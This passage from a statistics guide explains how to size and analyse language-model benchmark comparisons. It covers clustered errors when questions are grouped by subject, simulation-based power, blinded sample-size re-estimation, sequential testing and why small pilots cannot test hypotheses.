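Adding subjects reduces both terms. With 26 subjects and 50 questions in each, the study can detect an effect of 4.9 points using only 1,300 questions. Even without adding questions, spreading the original 700 over 50 subjects, with 14 in each, would lower the detectable effect to 5.3 points. The extra subjects have to belong to the set that the claim covers, and finding them may take the most work.

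*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives a similar example for text classifiers, with texts grouped by author and ρ = 0.1. If people label 400 texts, the margin of error is 4.3 points with 10 texts per author and 9.3 points with 50 per author.

### How much grouping matters on real benchmarks

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which researchers can calculate without choosing a value of ρ. For a paired comparison, researchers subtract the average difference from each question's difference, add up these deviations within each group, square the group sums and add the squares. They then take the square root of that total and divide it by n to get the standard error. If deviations within a group tend to have the same sign, the group sums are large and so is the standard error.

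He compared these with ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks. The last column gives a rough value of ρ, calculated using his counts of questions and groups and assuming that all groups are the same size.

| Benchmark | What the questions share | Ordinary error, in points | Clustered error, in points | Ratio | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A reading passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
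| RACE-H | A reading passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | The same problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

These are errors of single scores, so shared difficulty has not cancelled out. The groups are also passages and translations, which are much narrower than a subject such as law. Narrow groups still matter to a team that limits its claim to 14 named subjects, because law questions that share a case description form a group within law.

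Kotawala measured the ρ of a paired difference within the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. The running example requires the same quantity, but for differences between conditions instead of models. He also checked whether the benchmark has enough questions to detect, with 80% power, each of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of a leaderboard. It had too few for four of the gaps when he treated questions as independent, and for six when he grouped them by subject.

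The median ρ was 0.0010, but with about 859 questions per subject even that gives a design effect of 1.88. The largest ρ, 0.036, was for the 6.6-point gap between the models in fourth and fifth place. It gave a design effect of 31.5 and raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621, or 16 subjects if each still contributes about 859 questions. His counts of discordant questions imply a τ of about 9.3 points for this pair. The floor for 14 subjects is then 7.5 points, so adding questions in the same subjects could not give 80% power for a gap of 6.6 points. For a claim about the 14 subjects alone, there are still four unresolved gaps.

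Kotawala treats the result as a sensitivity analysis. When he left out one subject at a time, six gaps remained unresolved in 11 of the 14 cases, and five in the other three. Changing how the questions were grouped made more difference. The number of unresolved gaps fell back to four with random groups, but was five when he split every subject in half and nine when he grouped questions by difficulty. He had measured difficulty by how well the same ten models did on each question, so nobody could have sampled those groups in advance. Researchers should choose the grouping before they see results, and base it on how they or the benchmark's makers collected the questions.

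Grouping by subject can also make little difference. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), treating the 57 subjects of MMLU as groups raised one standard error only from 0.00402 to 0.00414. But the score combined MMLU with other benchmarks whose questions were still treated as independent, which would have diluted any effect.

### Why few subjects make intervals too narrow

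Clustered standard errors work well with hundreds of passages but less well with 14 subjects, for two reasons. First, researchers measure each subject's deviation from the average of the same 14 subjects. That average lies closer to them than the true average does, so the deviations are too small. With J subjects and equal numbers of questions in each, Miller's formula shrinks the variance estimate by a factor of (J − 1)/J, which makes it 7% too small with 14 subjects and 25% too small with four. Second, an estimate of spread from a few subjects is unreliable. If the subjects happen to resemble each other, the standard error is far too small, and a threshold of 1.96 does not account for this.

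The combined effect is easy to calculate if subjects have equal numbers of questions and their averages follow a normal distribution:

| Subjects | Correct threshold, in standard errors | False positives with Miller's formula and a threshold of 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.18 | 19% |
| 14 | 2.16 | 8% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 6% |

This roughly agrees with a rule of thumb from econometrics. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Cameron and a different Miller for a minimum of about 50 groups, and gives a false-positive rate of 8% to 12% for 11 to 20 groups.

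A cluster bootstrap does not solve the problem. The researchers draw 14 subjects at random from their 14, with replacement, keep all the questions of each drawn subject and calculate the average effect. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages as their interval. But the variation in these averages depends only on the differences among the 14 sampled subjects, so their variance has the same shortfall. With a single subject, every draw is identical, so the interval has zero width.

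Anglin simulated datasets in which each author wrote about 30 texts and ρ was about 0.1. Intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value about 65% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Coverage with the cluster bootstrap was below 90% when there were fewer than 20 authors. With 20 authors, a formula that corrected for the design effect had 93.0% coverage, which rose to 94.7% when she also used the t distribution. A hierarchical bootstrap, which also redraws the texts within each author, did as well after she added one artificial author with one success and one failure. With about three texts per author, though, the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were wider than necessary.

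The t-test on subject means corrects both faults because it divides by J − 1 and uses the wider t distribution. *DiagnosticIQ* ran paired t-tests on the closest pairs of leading models, once treating each question as an observation and once treating each rule as one. The question-level p-values were about a third as large as the rule-level ones, and none of the four pairs differed significantly at the rule level.

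Researchers can use other corrections if subjects have unequal numbers of questions or the analysis is a regression. One, CR2, enlarges the deviations to undo the shrinkage, and is usually combined with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on how unequal the groups are. With equal numbers of questions per subject, it gives the same standard error as the t-test on subject means, so the running example does not need it. In another, the wild cluster bootstrap, researchers assume no average effect, randomly flip the signs of whole subjects' deviations and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. Four subjects allow only 16 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 12.5%. A significant result at the 5% level needs at least six subjects.

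### Predicting the loss from earlier data

Qiu points out that these corrections are all limited because they estimate the spread between groups only from the groups in the study. He asks whether researchers could instead estimate that spread from other data and predict, before an evaluation, how much precision they would lose by using few groups.

Qiu's first test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. He had a small mathematics model attempt 20 variants of each of 250 templates, 64 times per variant. From these stored answers he drew sets of 100 problems, with 1,000 sets for each way of dividing the problems among templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with 10. An ordinary interval stayed about equally wide throughout, so with 10 templates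 it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

He first tested his predictions on the 100 original questions behind the templates, estimating ρ from 15 of them and checking the prediction on the other 85, with 20 random splits. The second test used SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 code repositories. He estimated ρ from 10 published sets of results and predicted how scores on 40 tasks would vary for 119 other sets. This ρ was 0.037, compared with 0.74 for the mathematics templates.

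The table shows the standard deviation of the score in each design, divided by the standard deviation in the least concentrated design. The least concentrated design used 100 templates for GSM-Symbolic and 40 randomly chosen tasks for SWE-bench.

| Groups × problems in each | Design effect alone | With finite-pool correction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 50 × 2 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
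| GSM-Symbolic, 20 × 5 | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 × 10 | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| SWE-bench, 8 × 5 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench, 4 × 10 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| SWE-bench, 2 × 20 | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| SWE-bench, 1 × 40 | 1.57 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

The finite-pool correction multiplies the variance between groups by 1 − (groups drawn)/(groups available), which is the 1 − q in Abadie and colleagues' rule. For example, only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so drawing eight of them gives a factor of 0.2, and the scores vary slightly less than with 40 random tasks. On GSM-Symbolic, the correction mainly affects the comparison design, whose 100 templates are a large share of those available. This makes the design's standard deviation unusually small and the ratios correspondingly large.

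In the running example, the factor is zero if the team uses all the subjects its claim covers. If it draws 14 subjects at random from a list of 20 eligible ones, the factor is 0.3, and the detectable effect is about 5.7 points with the same t values. The detectable effect reaches 7.0 points only when the list is very long.

Qiu also varied the amount of earlier data. The errors below are for the corrected prediction, with 10 templates of 10 problems each and two repositories of 20 tasks each. The last column shows how often an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score after he widened it by a factor of the square root of the estimated design effect.

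| Earlier data | Median ρ | Median error | 5–95% range of errors | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 questions | 0.67 | −6% | −38% to +20% | 0.90 |
| 9 questions | 0.70 | −5% | −26% to +11% | 0.91 |
| 15 questions | 0.74 | −2% | −11% to +16% | 0.93 |
| 24 questions | 0.78 | +4% | −12% to +13% | 0.93 |
| 3 sets of SWE-bench results | 0.035 | −1% | −11% to +13% | 0.94 |
| 5 sets | 0.040 | +2% | −9% to +26% | 0.94 |
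| 10 sets | 0.037 | +2% | −7% to +18% | 0.94 |
| 20 sets | 0.038 | +2% | −5% to +10% | 0.94 |

For comparison, cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. Earlier data are therefore most valuable when the study itself has few groups. However, the 15 questions on GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, while a whole evaluation took 1,600, so such a pilot is only worth running if the team reuses its ρ.

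The method failed when Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Estimates of ρ ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 between splits, and the widened intervals covered the true score only 76% of the time with 10 templates. He suspects he had too little data to estimate ρ for such a measure, but could not rule out other causes. The results of his first analysis were also too favourable, because templates from the same original question appeared on both sides of the split.

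A different problem arose with MATH-500, which has no information about shared sources. Qiu grouped its problems by subject and difficulty level, and the formula predicted a ratio of 3.14, close to the measured 2.87. But the scores varied because each draw contained a different mix of subjects and levels. When he fixed the mix, ordinary intervals covered the true score 99% of the time. The team in the running example avoids this problem by running 50 questions in every subject.

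Qiu's results are good evidence that the formula works for single scores, but they provide little evidence about τ because he did not compare two conditions. He also warns that ρ is specific to a model and benchmark. It ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the SWE-bench results, so a prediction that is right for a typical system can be wrong for another.

### Where to get ρ or τ

The best source is an earlier experiment with both conditions and results for every question. The researchers calculate the average paired difference in each subject and take the variance of these averages. They then have to subtract the part that comes from the limited number of questions:

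τ² = variance of the subject averages − w/m

Skipping the subtraction would greatly exaggerate τ. In the running example, w/m is 0.1939/50 = 0.0039. Even if pressure had the same effect in every subject, the 14 subject averages would have a standard deviation of about 6.2 points. A true τ of 6 points would raise it to about 8.6. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the usual estimate of τ is zero, but this does not show that the effect is the same in every subject. Miller advises researchers who use only part of an earlier data set to draw whole groups, to preserve the resemblance within them.

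Data from several models are better than data from one. Kotawala's results include ρ and the discordant questions for each pair of models, so τ can be calculated from them. The implied τ is close to zero for pairs of near-identical models, and about 4.2, 5.4 and 9.3 points for the three pairs with the largest ρ. These values make the 6 points in the running example plausible, but the difference between two models may vary by subject for other reasons than the effect of pressure on one model does. An earlier pressure experiment on another model would be closer to what the team needs.

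A small pilot usually gives a poor estimate of ρ. *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?* (Eldridge, Costelloe and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations of pilots for medical trials that assign whole groups, such as general practices, to a treatment. It concludes that pilots are usually too small to estimate ρ well enough, and that the resulting sample sizes tend to be too low and very imprecise. *Is a pilot study useful to determine the size of a cluster randomised trial?* (Kerry, Eldridge and colleagues) gives an example with ρ = 0.05 and 50 people per group, the same design effect of 3.45 as above, where the main trial needed 34 groups. When the pilot had five groups, half of the simulated pilots gave a sample size of 27 groups or fewer, a tenth gave 10 or fewer, and another tenth gave 59 or more.

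Five groups is not unusually few. Simpson, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial*, reviewed 170 such pilots and found a median of four groups per treatment arm, both overall and among the pilots that set out to estimate ρ. They repeat earlier advice against relying on a single pilot alone to estimate ρ.

Qiu's success with 15 questions is consistent with this, because his ρ was 0.74 and an error of 0.05 hardly matters at that size. If ρ were 0.05, the same error could double the value or reduce it to zero. The running example is closer to the medical case. Suppose the team ran a complete earlier study with 14 subjects and 50 questions in each, and the true τ was 6 points. If the subject averages follow a normal distribution, 95% of such studies would give an estimate of τ between 0 and about 10 points.

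Where no good estimate exists, researchers can plan for a range. Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation*, stress how strongly the required sample depends on small differences in ρ, and combine expert judgement with a statistical model to arrive at plausible values. For language models, experts may find τ easier to judge than ρ, since they can say how much they would expect the effect of pressure to differ between law and chemistry. The running example gives these results, always with 50 questions per subject:

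| τ, in points | Detectable effect with 14 subjects | Floor with 14 subjects | Subjects needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 18 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 26 |
| 9 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 40 |

The first row shows 5.1 points instead of 4.7 because the t values allow for an unknown τ even when it is zero. If the team thinks τ could be 9 points, it needs 40 subjects and 2,000 questions to be safe. Simulation can show how much power a smaller design would lose. If the team can only get 14 subjects, extra questions can't make up for the missing subjects when τ is that large. The team should then limit its confirmatory claim to those 14 subjects, for which 700 questions are enough.

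## Handling assumptions that remain uncertain

The number of questions in the running example depends on three unknown quantities: the base rate, the discordant share ψ and the effect variation τ. Before the study, the researchers can simulate it under many combinations of assumptions. During the study, they can estimate some of these quantities from the first results and adjust the number of questions.

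### Simulating the study in advance

In a simulation, a computer runs the planned study thousands of times with rates that the researchers have set, and counts the significant results. A formula only works for the analysis that it describes, whereas a simulation can include unequal numbers of questions, judge errors and any other detail of the plan. For the running example, with a t-test on the means of 14 subjects, the steps are:

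1. Draw a neutral rate for each subject. A beta distribution works well because it stays between 0 and 1. With parameters 1.9 and 17.1, its mean is 10% and its standard deviation 6.7 points.
2. Draw an effect for each subject from a normal distribution with mean δ and standard deviation τ. Add it to the neutral rate p₀ to get the subject's rate under pressure, p₁.
3. Draw the questions, either 50 per subject or as many as the benchmark really offers.
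4. Generate a pair of yes/no results for each question. The model gives way in both conditions with probability p₀p₁ + r√(p₀(1 − p₀)p₁(1 − p₁)), where r is the correlation between the two results. Subtracting this probability from p₁ gives the probability that it gives way only under pressure, and subtracting it from p₀ gives the probability that it does so only in the neutral condition. A higher r lowers ψ, so the researchers adjust r until ψ has the value they want to test.
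5. Run the exact planned analysis, including any exclusions, and record whether the result is significant.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 10,000 times and calculate the share of significant results.
7. Repeat everything for each plausible combination of base rate, ψ and τ.

With rates of 10% and 15%, setting r to 0.093 reproduces the proportions in the invented run of 400. Some combinations are impossible. For example, at a base rate of 5% and a target effect of 5 points, ψ cannot exceed 0.15.

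The researchers should first set the average effect to zero, while still letting effects vary between subjects, and check that about 5% of the results are significant. Chance alone should keep the figure between 4.6% and 5.4% with 10,000 repetitions, or between 3.6% and 6.4% with 1,000. If τ is 6 points and the claim covers new subjects, McNemar's test on all 700 questions would give about 15% false positives, because it ignores a design effect of 1.88.

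A failed check can also come from a fault in the simulation. Step 2 sometimes produces a negative rate under pressure, which the program must replace with zero. This makes the average effect slightly positive, so some apparent false positives would be correct detections. The program can restore an average of zero by swapping each subject's two rates with probability one half. When simulating power, the researchers should instead adjust the mean in step 2 until the true average effect is 5 points.

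For simple cases, they can compare the simulation with a formula. The table gives the power of the t-test for a 5-point effect with 14 subjects and 50 questions in each, calculated from the noncentral t distribution:

| τ, in points | ψ = 0.10 | ψ = 0.20 | ψ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 79% | 61% |
| 3 | 90% | 70% | 55% |
| 6 | 65% | 52% | 43% |
| 9 | 41% | 36% | 31% |

The last column requires a base rate of at least 12.5%. Apart from this requirement, the base rate has little influence in a paired design once ψ is fixed, unless the simulation includes judge errors. Small differences from the table are to be expected because real subject effects cannot follow a normal distribution exactly.

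Ready-made software may simulate a simpler study than the one planned. The power function in Chandrahas's evalci library can simulate two models that tend to get the same questions wrong, but he describes its correlation setting as a simplification and its results as indicative, and it has no setting for effects that vary by subject. Researchers with results from an earlier experiment can resample those instead of assuming rates. When Kotawala did this for three pairs of models, McNemar's test had 69% to 72% power with 80% of the recommended number of questions, and 88% to 89% power with 120% of that number. If effects vary between subjects, researchers should resample whole subjects.

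The same simulation can show how often the study would end inconclusively. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* uses confidence intervals for this. In the running example, step 5 would also record how often the 90% interval lies entirely within ±5 points, which is the power of the equivalence test.

### Planning for the worst case or for the average

A grid of results does not tell the researchers which row to plan for. They can choose the worst combination they consider plausible, or they can give each combination a probability and average the power. Suppose ψ is 0.20, the claim covers new subjects, and the researchers give τ values of 0, 3, 6 and 9 points probabilities of 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. With 50 questions per subject, the power for a 5-point effect is:

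| Subjects | Questions | τ = 0 | τ = 3 | τ = 6 | τ = 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 700 | 79% | 70% | 52% | 36% | 63% |
| 21 | 1,050 | 93% | 88% | 71% | 52% | 80% |
| 40 | 2,000 | over 99% | 99% | 95% | 81% | 96% |

Planning for the worst case requires 40 subjects. If τ is really 3 points, 18 would have been enough, and the team will have paid for more than twice as many questions as it needed. The team might also abandon a useful study because it seems too expensive. The risk of planning too large a study grows if researchers assume the worst value for every quantity at once, since that combination may be very unlikely.

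With 21 subjects, the average power is 80%, but the researchers think there is a 40% chance that the power is 71% or less. The average also depends on the probabilities they assign, and a team that wants a small study can easily convince itself that τ is low. Expert judgement, like that used by Tishkovskaya and colleagues for ρ, would be a better basis for these probabilities, especially if the experts do not know which sample size the team can afford.

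Researchers should calculate power under each assumption and then average the results, rather than average the assumptions first. In this example, a study with 21 subjects has 84% power at the average τ of 3.9 points, but its average power is only 80%.

If questions and subjects are easy to add, planning for the worst case is the better choice, because the team doesn't have to defend a set of probabilities. If they are hard to add, the team can plan for 80% average power and also set a minimum for the worst case, such as 60%. It should report both figures.

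### Updating the number of questions without looking at the effect

The first results remove some of the uncertainty. In blinded re-estimation, researchers use early results to estimate quantities such as the base rate, without looking at the difference between the conditions. Clinical statisticians call this first part of the study an internal pilot because its data stay in the final analysis, whereas data from an external pilot are not used in the confirmatory test.

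Baumann, Pilz and Kieser (2022), in *blindrecalc*, a software package for planning such trials, describe the procedure for yes/no outcomes. In the running example with separate sets of questions, it works like this:

1. The researchers start with a best guess. For a rise from 10% to 15%, they need 683 questions per condition.
2. They run about half of these, say 350 per condition, and count the abandoned answers in both conditions together. The model has abandoned 84 of 700 answers, so the pooled rate is 12%.
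3. They assume that the difference equals the target effect of 5 points and place the two rates symmetrically around 12%, at 9.5% and 14.5%.
4. The variances are 0.0860 and 0.1240, which sum to 0.2100. The new number is 7.85 × 0.2100 / 0.05², or 660 per condition with unrounded figures, so they run another 310 in each.

If the pooled rate had been 32.5%, the same steps would have given 1,374 questions per condition. The researchers should set a maximum in advance, and 1,566 is a natural choice because it is enough for any base rate. They can also set a minimum. Baumann and colleagues describe one version in which the sample size never goes below the original number and another in which the study may stop as soon as the first part is complete.

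While the base rate is unknown, a pooled rate of 12% does not reveal the effect, because it could come from 12% in each condition or from 5% in one and 19% in the other. But if earlier studies of the same model had established a neutral rate of 10%, researchers who saw a pooled rate of 15% could infer a rate of 20% under pressure, and would effectively have seen the result.

In a paired design, the researchers count the questions on which the two conditions disagree, ignoring the direction. Suppose they planned for 621 questions with ψ = 0.20, and the conditions disagree on 72 of the first 300. The estimate of ψ is then 0.24, and the new sample size is 7.85 × (0.24 − 0.0025) / 0.05², or 746 questions. The count of disagreements is not perfectly blind either, because the difference between the two rates can never exceed ψ. If the conditions disagreed on only 3% of the questions, the researchers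 would know that the observed difference was at most 3 points.

The first part has to be large enough to give a useful estimate. In the running example, the 95% interval for ψ after 300 questions corresponds to a required sample size of 594 to 898 questions. If the researchers had run only 50 questions and obtained the same estimate of ψ, the range would be 374 to 1,118. *Blinded sample size re-estimation accounting for uncertainty in mid-trial estimation* (2026) mentions clinical trials that recalculated their size after just 12 or 22 participants. For continuous outcomes, it proposes planning with an upper confidence limit for the variance instead of the estimate. If the researchers used a one-sided 80% upper limit for ψ after 300 questions, they would plan for 811 questions instead of 746.

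### What re-estimation does to false positives

For yes/no outcomes, the clinical literature shows that adjusting a study's sample size partway through adds very little risk of false positives if the adjustment is blind. Baumann and colleagues cite Friede and Kieser's finding that the chi-squared test has nearly the same false-positive rate with and without re-estimation. In both cases, the rate can slightly exceed the test's nominal level. In an example with a target effect of 20 points and a one-sided level of 2.5%, lowering the nominal level to 2.32% kept the actual rate below 2.5% at every pooled rate examined. Power stayed close to 80% over a wide range of pooled rates, whereas a study of fixed size could have far too much or too little power.

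Xu, Li and Friede (2026) prove in *A Unified Framework for Robust Blinded Sample Size Re-estimation* that, for a broad class of outcomes, the false-positive rate approaches its nominal level in large samples. Their simulations cover continuous outcomes and counts but not yes/no results. For continuous outcomes without outliers and a nominal level of 2.5%, the standard blinded method had a false-positive rate of 2.4% to 2.6%. A version that used the group labels to estimate the variance had a rate of about 2.7%. With only five participants per group in the first part, the blinded method had 75% power instead of the intended 80%, so a very small first part affected power more than the false-positive rate.

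Re-estimating ψ is safe for McNemar's test because, if pressure makes no difference on any question, each disagreement is equally likely to go in either direction, however many there are. Choosing the number of questions by the count of disagreements therefore cannot favour one direction. This argument does not apply if pressure raises the rate in some subjects and lowers it in others so that the average change is zero.

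Looking at other outcomes can undo the blinding. Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr (2015), in *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment*, show for normally distributed outcomes that using blinded data on a second outcome can raise the false-positive rate if the treatment affects that outcome. The inflation can be larger when the treatment affects the second outcome more strongly or when the two outcomes are more closely correlated. In the running example, the model might apologise mostly under pressure, so anyone who sees the apologies can guess the condition. Before the study starts, the team can prevent this by writing a script that prints only the pooled rate or ψ.

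Grouped designs are harder because researchers also have to estimate how much results vary between groups. Grayling, Mander and Wason (2018), in *Blinded and unblinded sample size reestimation procedures for stepped‐wedge cluster randomized trials*, studied trials in which groups such as hospitals switch to a new treatment one after another. Their blinded re-estimation method uses each result's hospital and period but not its treatment. When the assumed variances were half the true ones, re-estimation raised power by up to 41% and brought it above the intended level. This finding covers only power with normally distributed outcomes, so it does not show how re-estimation affects false positives in a study with 14 subjects and yes/no results. The team can check this by adding re-estimation to step 5 of its simulation.

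Grayling and colleagues keep the number of groups fixed and change only the number of participants in each. In the running example, adding questions to each subject would help if ψ is high but hardly at all if τ is high. A high τ calls for more subjects, so the team would need a reserve list of eligible subjects in random order.

Early data also provide little information about τ, because with only 25 questions per subject, chance alone gives the subject averages a standard deviation of about 9 points. A *Correction* to the protocol of a low back pain trial illustrates the temptation to rely on early data anyway. The researchers had provisionally assumed a ρ of 0.05 between patients of the same physiotherapist. After 40 patients, the pooled data gave a ρ close to zero, so they lowered the assumption to 0.01. With nine patients per physiotherapist, this reduced the design effect from 1.40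 to 1.08 and the sample size from about 205 to 158. The 40 patients alone would have been weak grounds for the change, but the researchers also had past experience that such effects were small, and they did not lower ρ all the way to zero.

### Looking at the effect before the end

Researchers may also want to stop as soon as the effect is clear, which requires a stricter threshold than the usual 1.96 standard errors. Testing at the usual threshold both halfway and at the end raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 8.3%, and five equally spaced tests raise it to about 14%.

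A group-sequential design fixes the number of looks in advance and sets thresholds that keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look, which is 2.18 standard errors for two looks. O'Brien and Fleming's method is very strict at first and almost normal at the end, with thresholds of 2.80 and 1.98. For the running example with ψ = 0.20 and 80% power, the standard values give:

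| Design | Maximum questions | Average if the effect is 5 points | Average if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 621 | 621 | 621 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, two looks | 626 | 560 | 624 |
| Pocock, two looks | 690 | 530 | 680 |

With five looks at the data, the maximum sample size rises to about 763 questions under Pocock's design and about 638 under O'Brien and Fleming's. These designs save the most questions when the effect is much larger than the target. They save almost none when there is no effect, unless the researchers add a rule for stopping early when the results look unpromising.

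Stopping early also exaggerates the estimated effect. After 345 questions, the standard error is 2.4 points, so Pocock's design stops for an increase only if the estimate is at least 5.2 points. Every study that stops there for an increase therefore reports an effect of more than 5 points, even if the true effect is 3. This matters to a team that wants to estimate the size of the effect as well as detect it.

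In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's sequential testing method to stored results from vision-language models, comparing 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models on a leaderboard. The method usually saved at least 60% of the questions for pairs more than 2 points apart, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all 14,400. It separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, but it could use up to twelve times as many questions on a difficult pair. The comparison therefore shows that 1,200 questions were often too few. It does not show that sequential testing is more efficient per question, and Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed-size test is more powerful for the same number of questions.

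### Tests that allow a stop at any time

For a team that wants to check its results after every question, anytime-valid tests are more suitable than group-sequential designs. They keep the false-positive rate at or below 5% whenever the researchers stop, even if they stop because their money runs out. Kotawala's version for paired results works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1, on the direction of each disagreement between the two conditions. If both directions are equally likely, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researchers can therefore declare a significant result as soon as the stake reaches 20.

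With b disagreements in one direction and c in the other, the stake is the average of

θᵇ(1 − θ)ᶜ / 0.5ᵇ⁺ᶜ

over values of θ from 0.01 to 0.99, leaving out 0.5. For the invented run of 400 questions, with 50 disagreements one way and 30 the other, the stake is only about 1.7, although McNemar's test was significant. If the same ratio continued, it would take about 170 disagreements, or 850 questions, to reach 20.

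In Kotawala's simulations, this test stopped on average after 1.84 to 2.32 times as many questions as a fixed design requires. For the running example, that would be roughly 1,140 to 1,440 questions instead of 621. The false-positive rates were 3.5% and 4.3%, so the test was somewhat stricter than necessary. On the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, the benchmark was too small for five of the nine gaps, up from four.

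Several other evaluation methods use the same principle. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly. It chooses questions based on these predictions and gives an interval for the model's accuracy that remains valid whenever testing stops. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) addresses how to decide whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it or left it unchanged within a tolerance. People have to label the answers, which is expensive, so a judge model helps choose which ones they label.

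The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that the savings from sequential methods depend on how difficult the comparison is. A fixed paired design with blinded re-estimation of ψ is the better choice for the running example, because a program reads the chosen letter and another question costs little. An anytime-valid test makes more sense if people must label every answer, if the effect may be far above the target, or if the run could end without warning.

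### Ordering the questions so that no subject drops out

Stopping early can change which subjects the study covers. If the team runs the MMLU-Pro subjects in alphabetical order and stops halfway, it has tested biology and chemistry but not law or psychology. If the effect were 9 points in the first seven subjects and 1 point in the other seven, the interim estimate would be close to 9 points instead of 5.

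The team should therefore arrange the questions in blocks before the study starts. Each block contains one randomly chosen question from each of the 14 subjects, and each question runs under both conditions before the next one begins. With 50 blocks, an interim look after 25 blocks covers 350 questions, 25 from each subject. The team should look at the results only when a block is complete. This order also helps with blinded re-estimation, since ψ may differ between subjects.

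Blocks keep the subjects balanced, but they do not make the questions independent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how vision-language models read price charts, groups its questions into episodes and warns that a random order does not remove the dependence within an episode. Its anytime-valid test can therefore use the score of a whole episode or block as one observation. In the running example, that score is the average paired difference in a block of 14 questions. If the average effect over the 14 subjects is zero, the expected score of every block is also zero, even if pressure raises the rate in law and lowers it in chemistry. Kotawala's bets on single questions would not be fair in that case.

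A claim about new subjects requires treating each whole subject as one observation instead of using block scores, because every block contains the same 14 subjects and repeats their particular effects. The team would draw subjects in random order from the list of eligible ones and look at the results only after finishing all the questions in a subject. If the team stopped early, some eligible subjects would be left out, but those already tested would still be a random sample.

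If the team keeps the 14 interleaved subjects for this wider claim, it has to adjust the group-sequential thresholds. With τ = 6 points, the variance of the estimated effect is 0.00081 after 25 blocks and 0.00053 after 50. The halfway look therefore has 66% of the final information, while standard thresholds for equally spaced looks are calculated for 50%.

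## Why a small pilot cannot test the hypothesis

Before running hundreds of questions, many teams run a pilot, a small version of the study whose data stay out of the confirmatory test. A small pilot has too few questions to test whether the effect exists. Suppose the team in the running example runs 20 questions under both conditions. A study that can detect an effect of 5 percentage points needs 621 independent questions.

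### Twenty questions give about four disagreements

If the discordant share ψ is 0.20, the two conditions disagree on about four of the 20 questions. The exact version of McNemar's test asks how likely such a lopsided split would be if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way. If all k disagreements go in the same direction, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. That gives 12.5% for four disagreements, 6.25% for five and 3.1% for six. The pilot therefore needs at least six disagreements, all in one direction, to be significant at the 5% level. (From nine upwards the test tolerates an exception, but a pilot of this size rarely has nine.)

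The power for a 5-point effect follows in three steps:

1. The chance of six or more disagreements among 20 questions is 19.6%.
2. With a 5-point effect, the model gives way only under pressure on 12.5% of the questions and only in the neutral condition on 7.5%, so five in eight disagreements point towards pressure. The chance that six disagreements all point the same way is 0.625⁶ + 0.375⁶, or 6.2%.
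3. Multiplying the probability of each possible number of disagreements by the chance that it gives a significant split, and adding up the products, gives 1.0%.

The same test gives a non-significant result in 99.0% of pilots if the effect is 5 points and in 99.5% if pressure has no effect, so a non-significant result is almost no evidence for either possibility. Even if pressure raised the rate from 10% to 30%, with ψ = 0.30, the pilot would have only about 20% power.

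Switching to the ordinary McNemar test, which is more lenient, raises the pilot's power only to about 7%. Under that test, four disagreements in the same direction are significant because the statistic, (4 − 0)²/4 = 4.0, exceeds the threshold of 3.84, although the exact p-value is 12.5%.

### A significant result would exaggerate the effect

A pilot that does reach significance overstates the effect. Under the normal approximation, the standard error with 20 questions is √(0.1975/20) = 0.099, or 9.9 points. An estimate must therefore exceed 1.96 × 9.9 = 19.5 points to be significant, which is nearly four times the true effect of 5 points. The exact test requires an even larger estimate, because six disagreements in one direction correspond to 30 points.

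Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose two quantities that describe this problem. The Type S error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. Both depend on the true effect δ and the standard error s. If Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x, then

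power = Φ(δ/s − 1.96) + Φ(−δ/s − 1.96)

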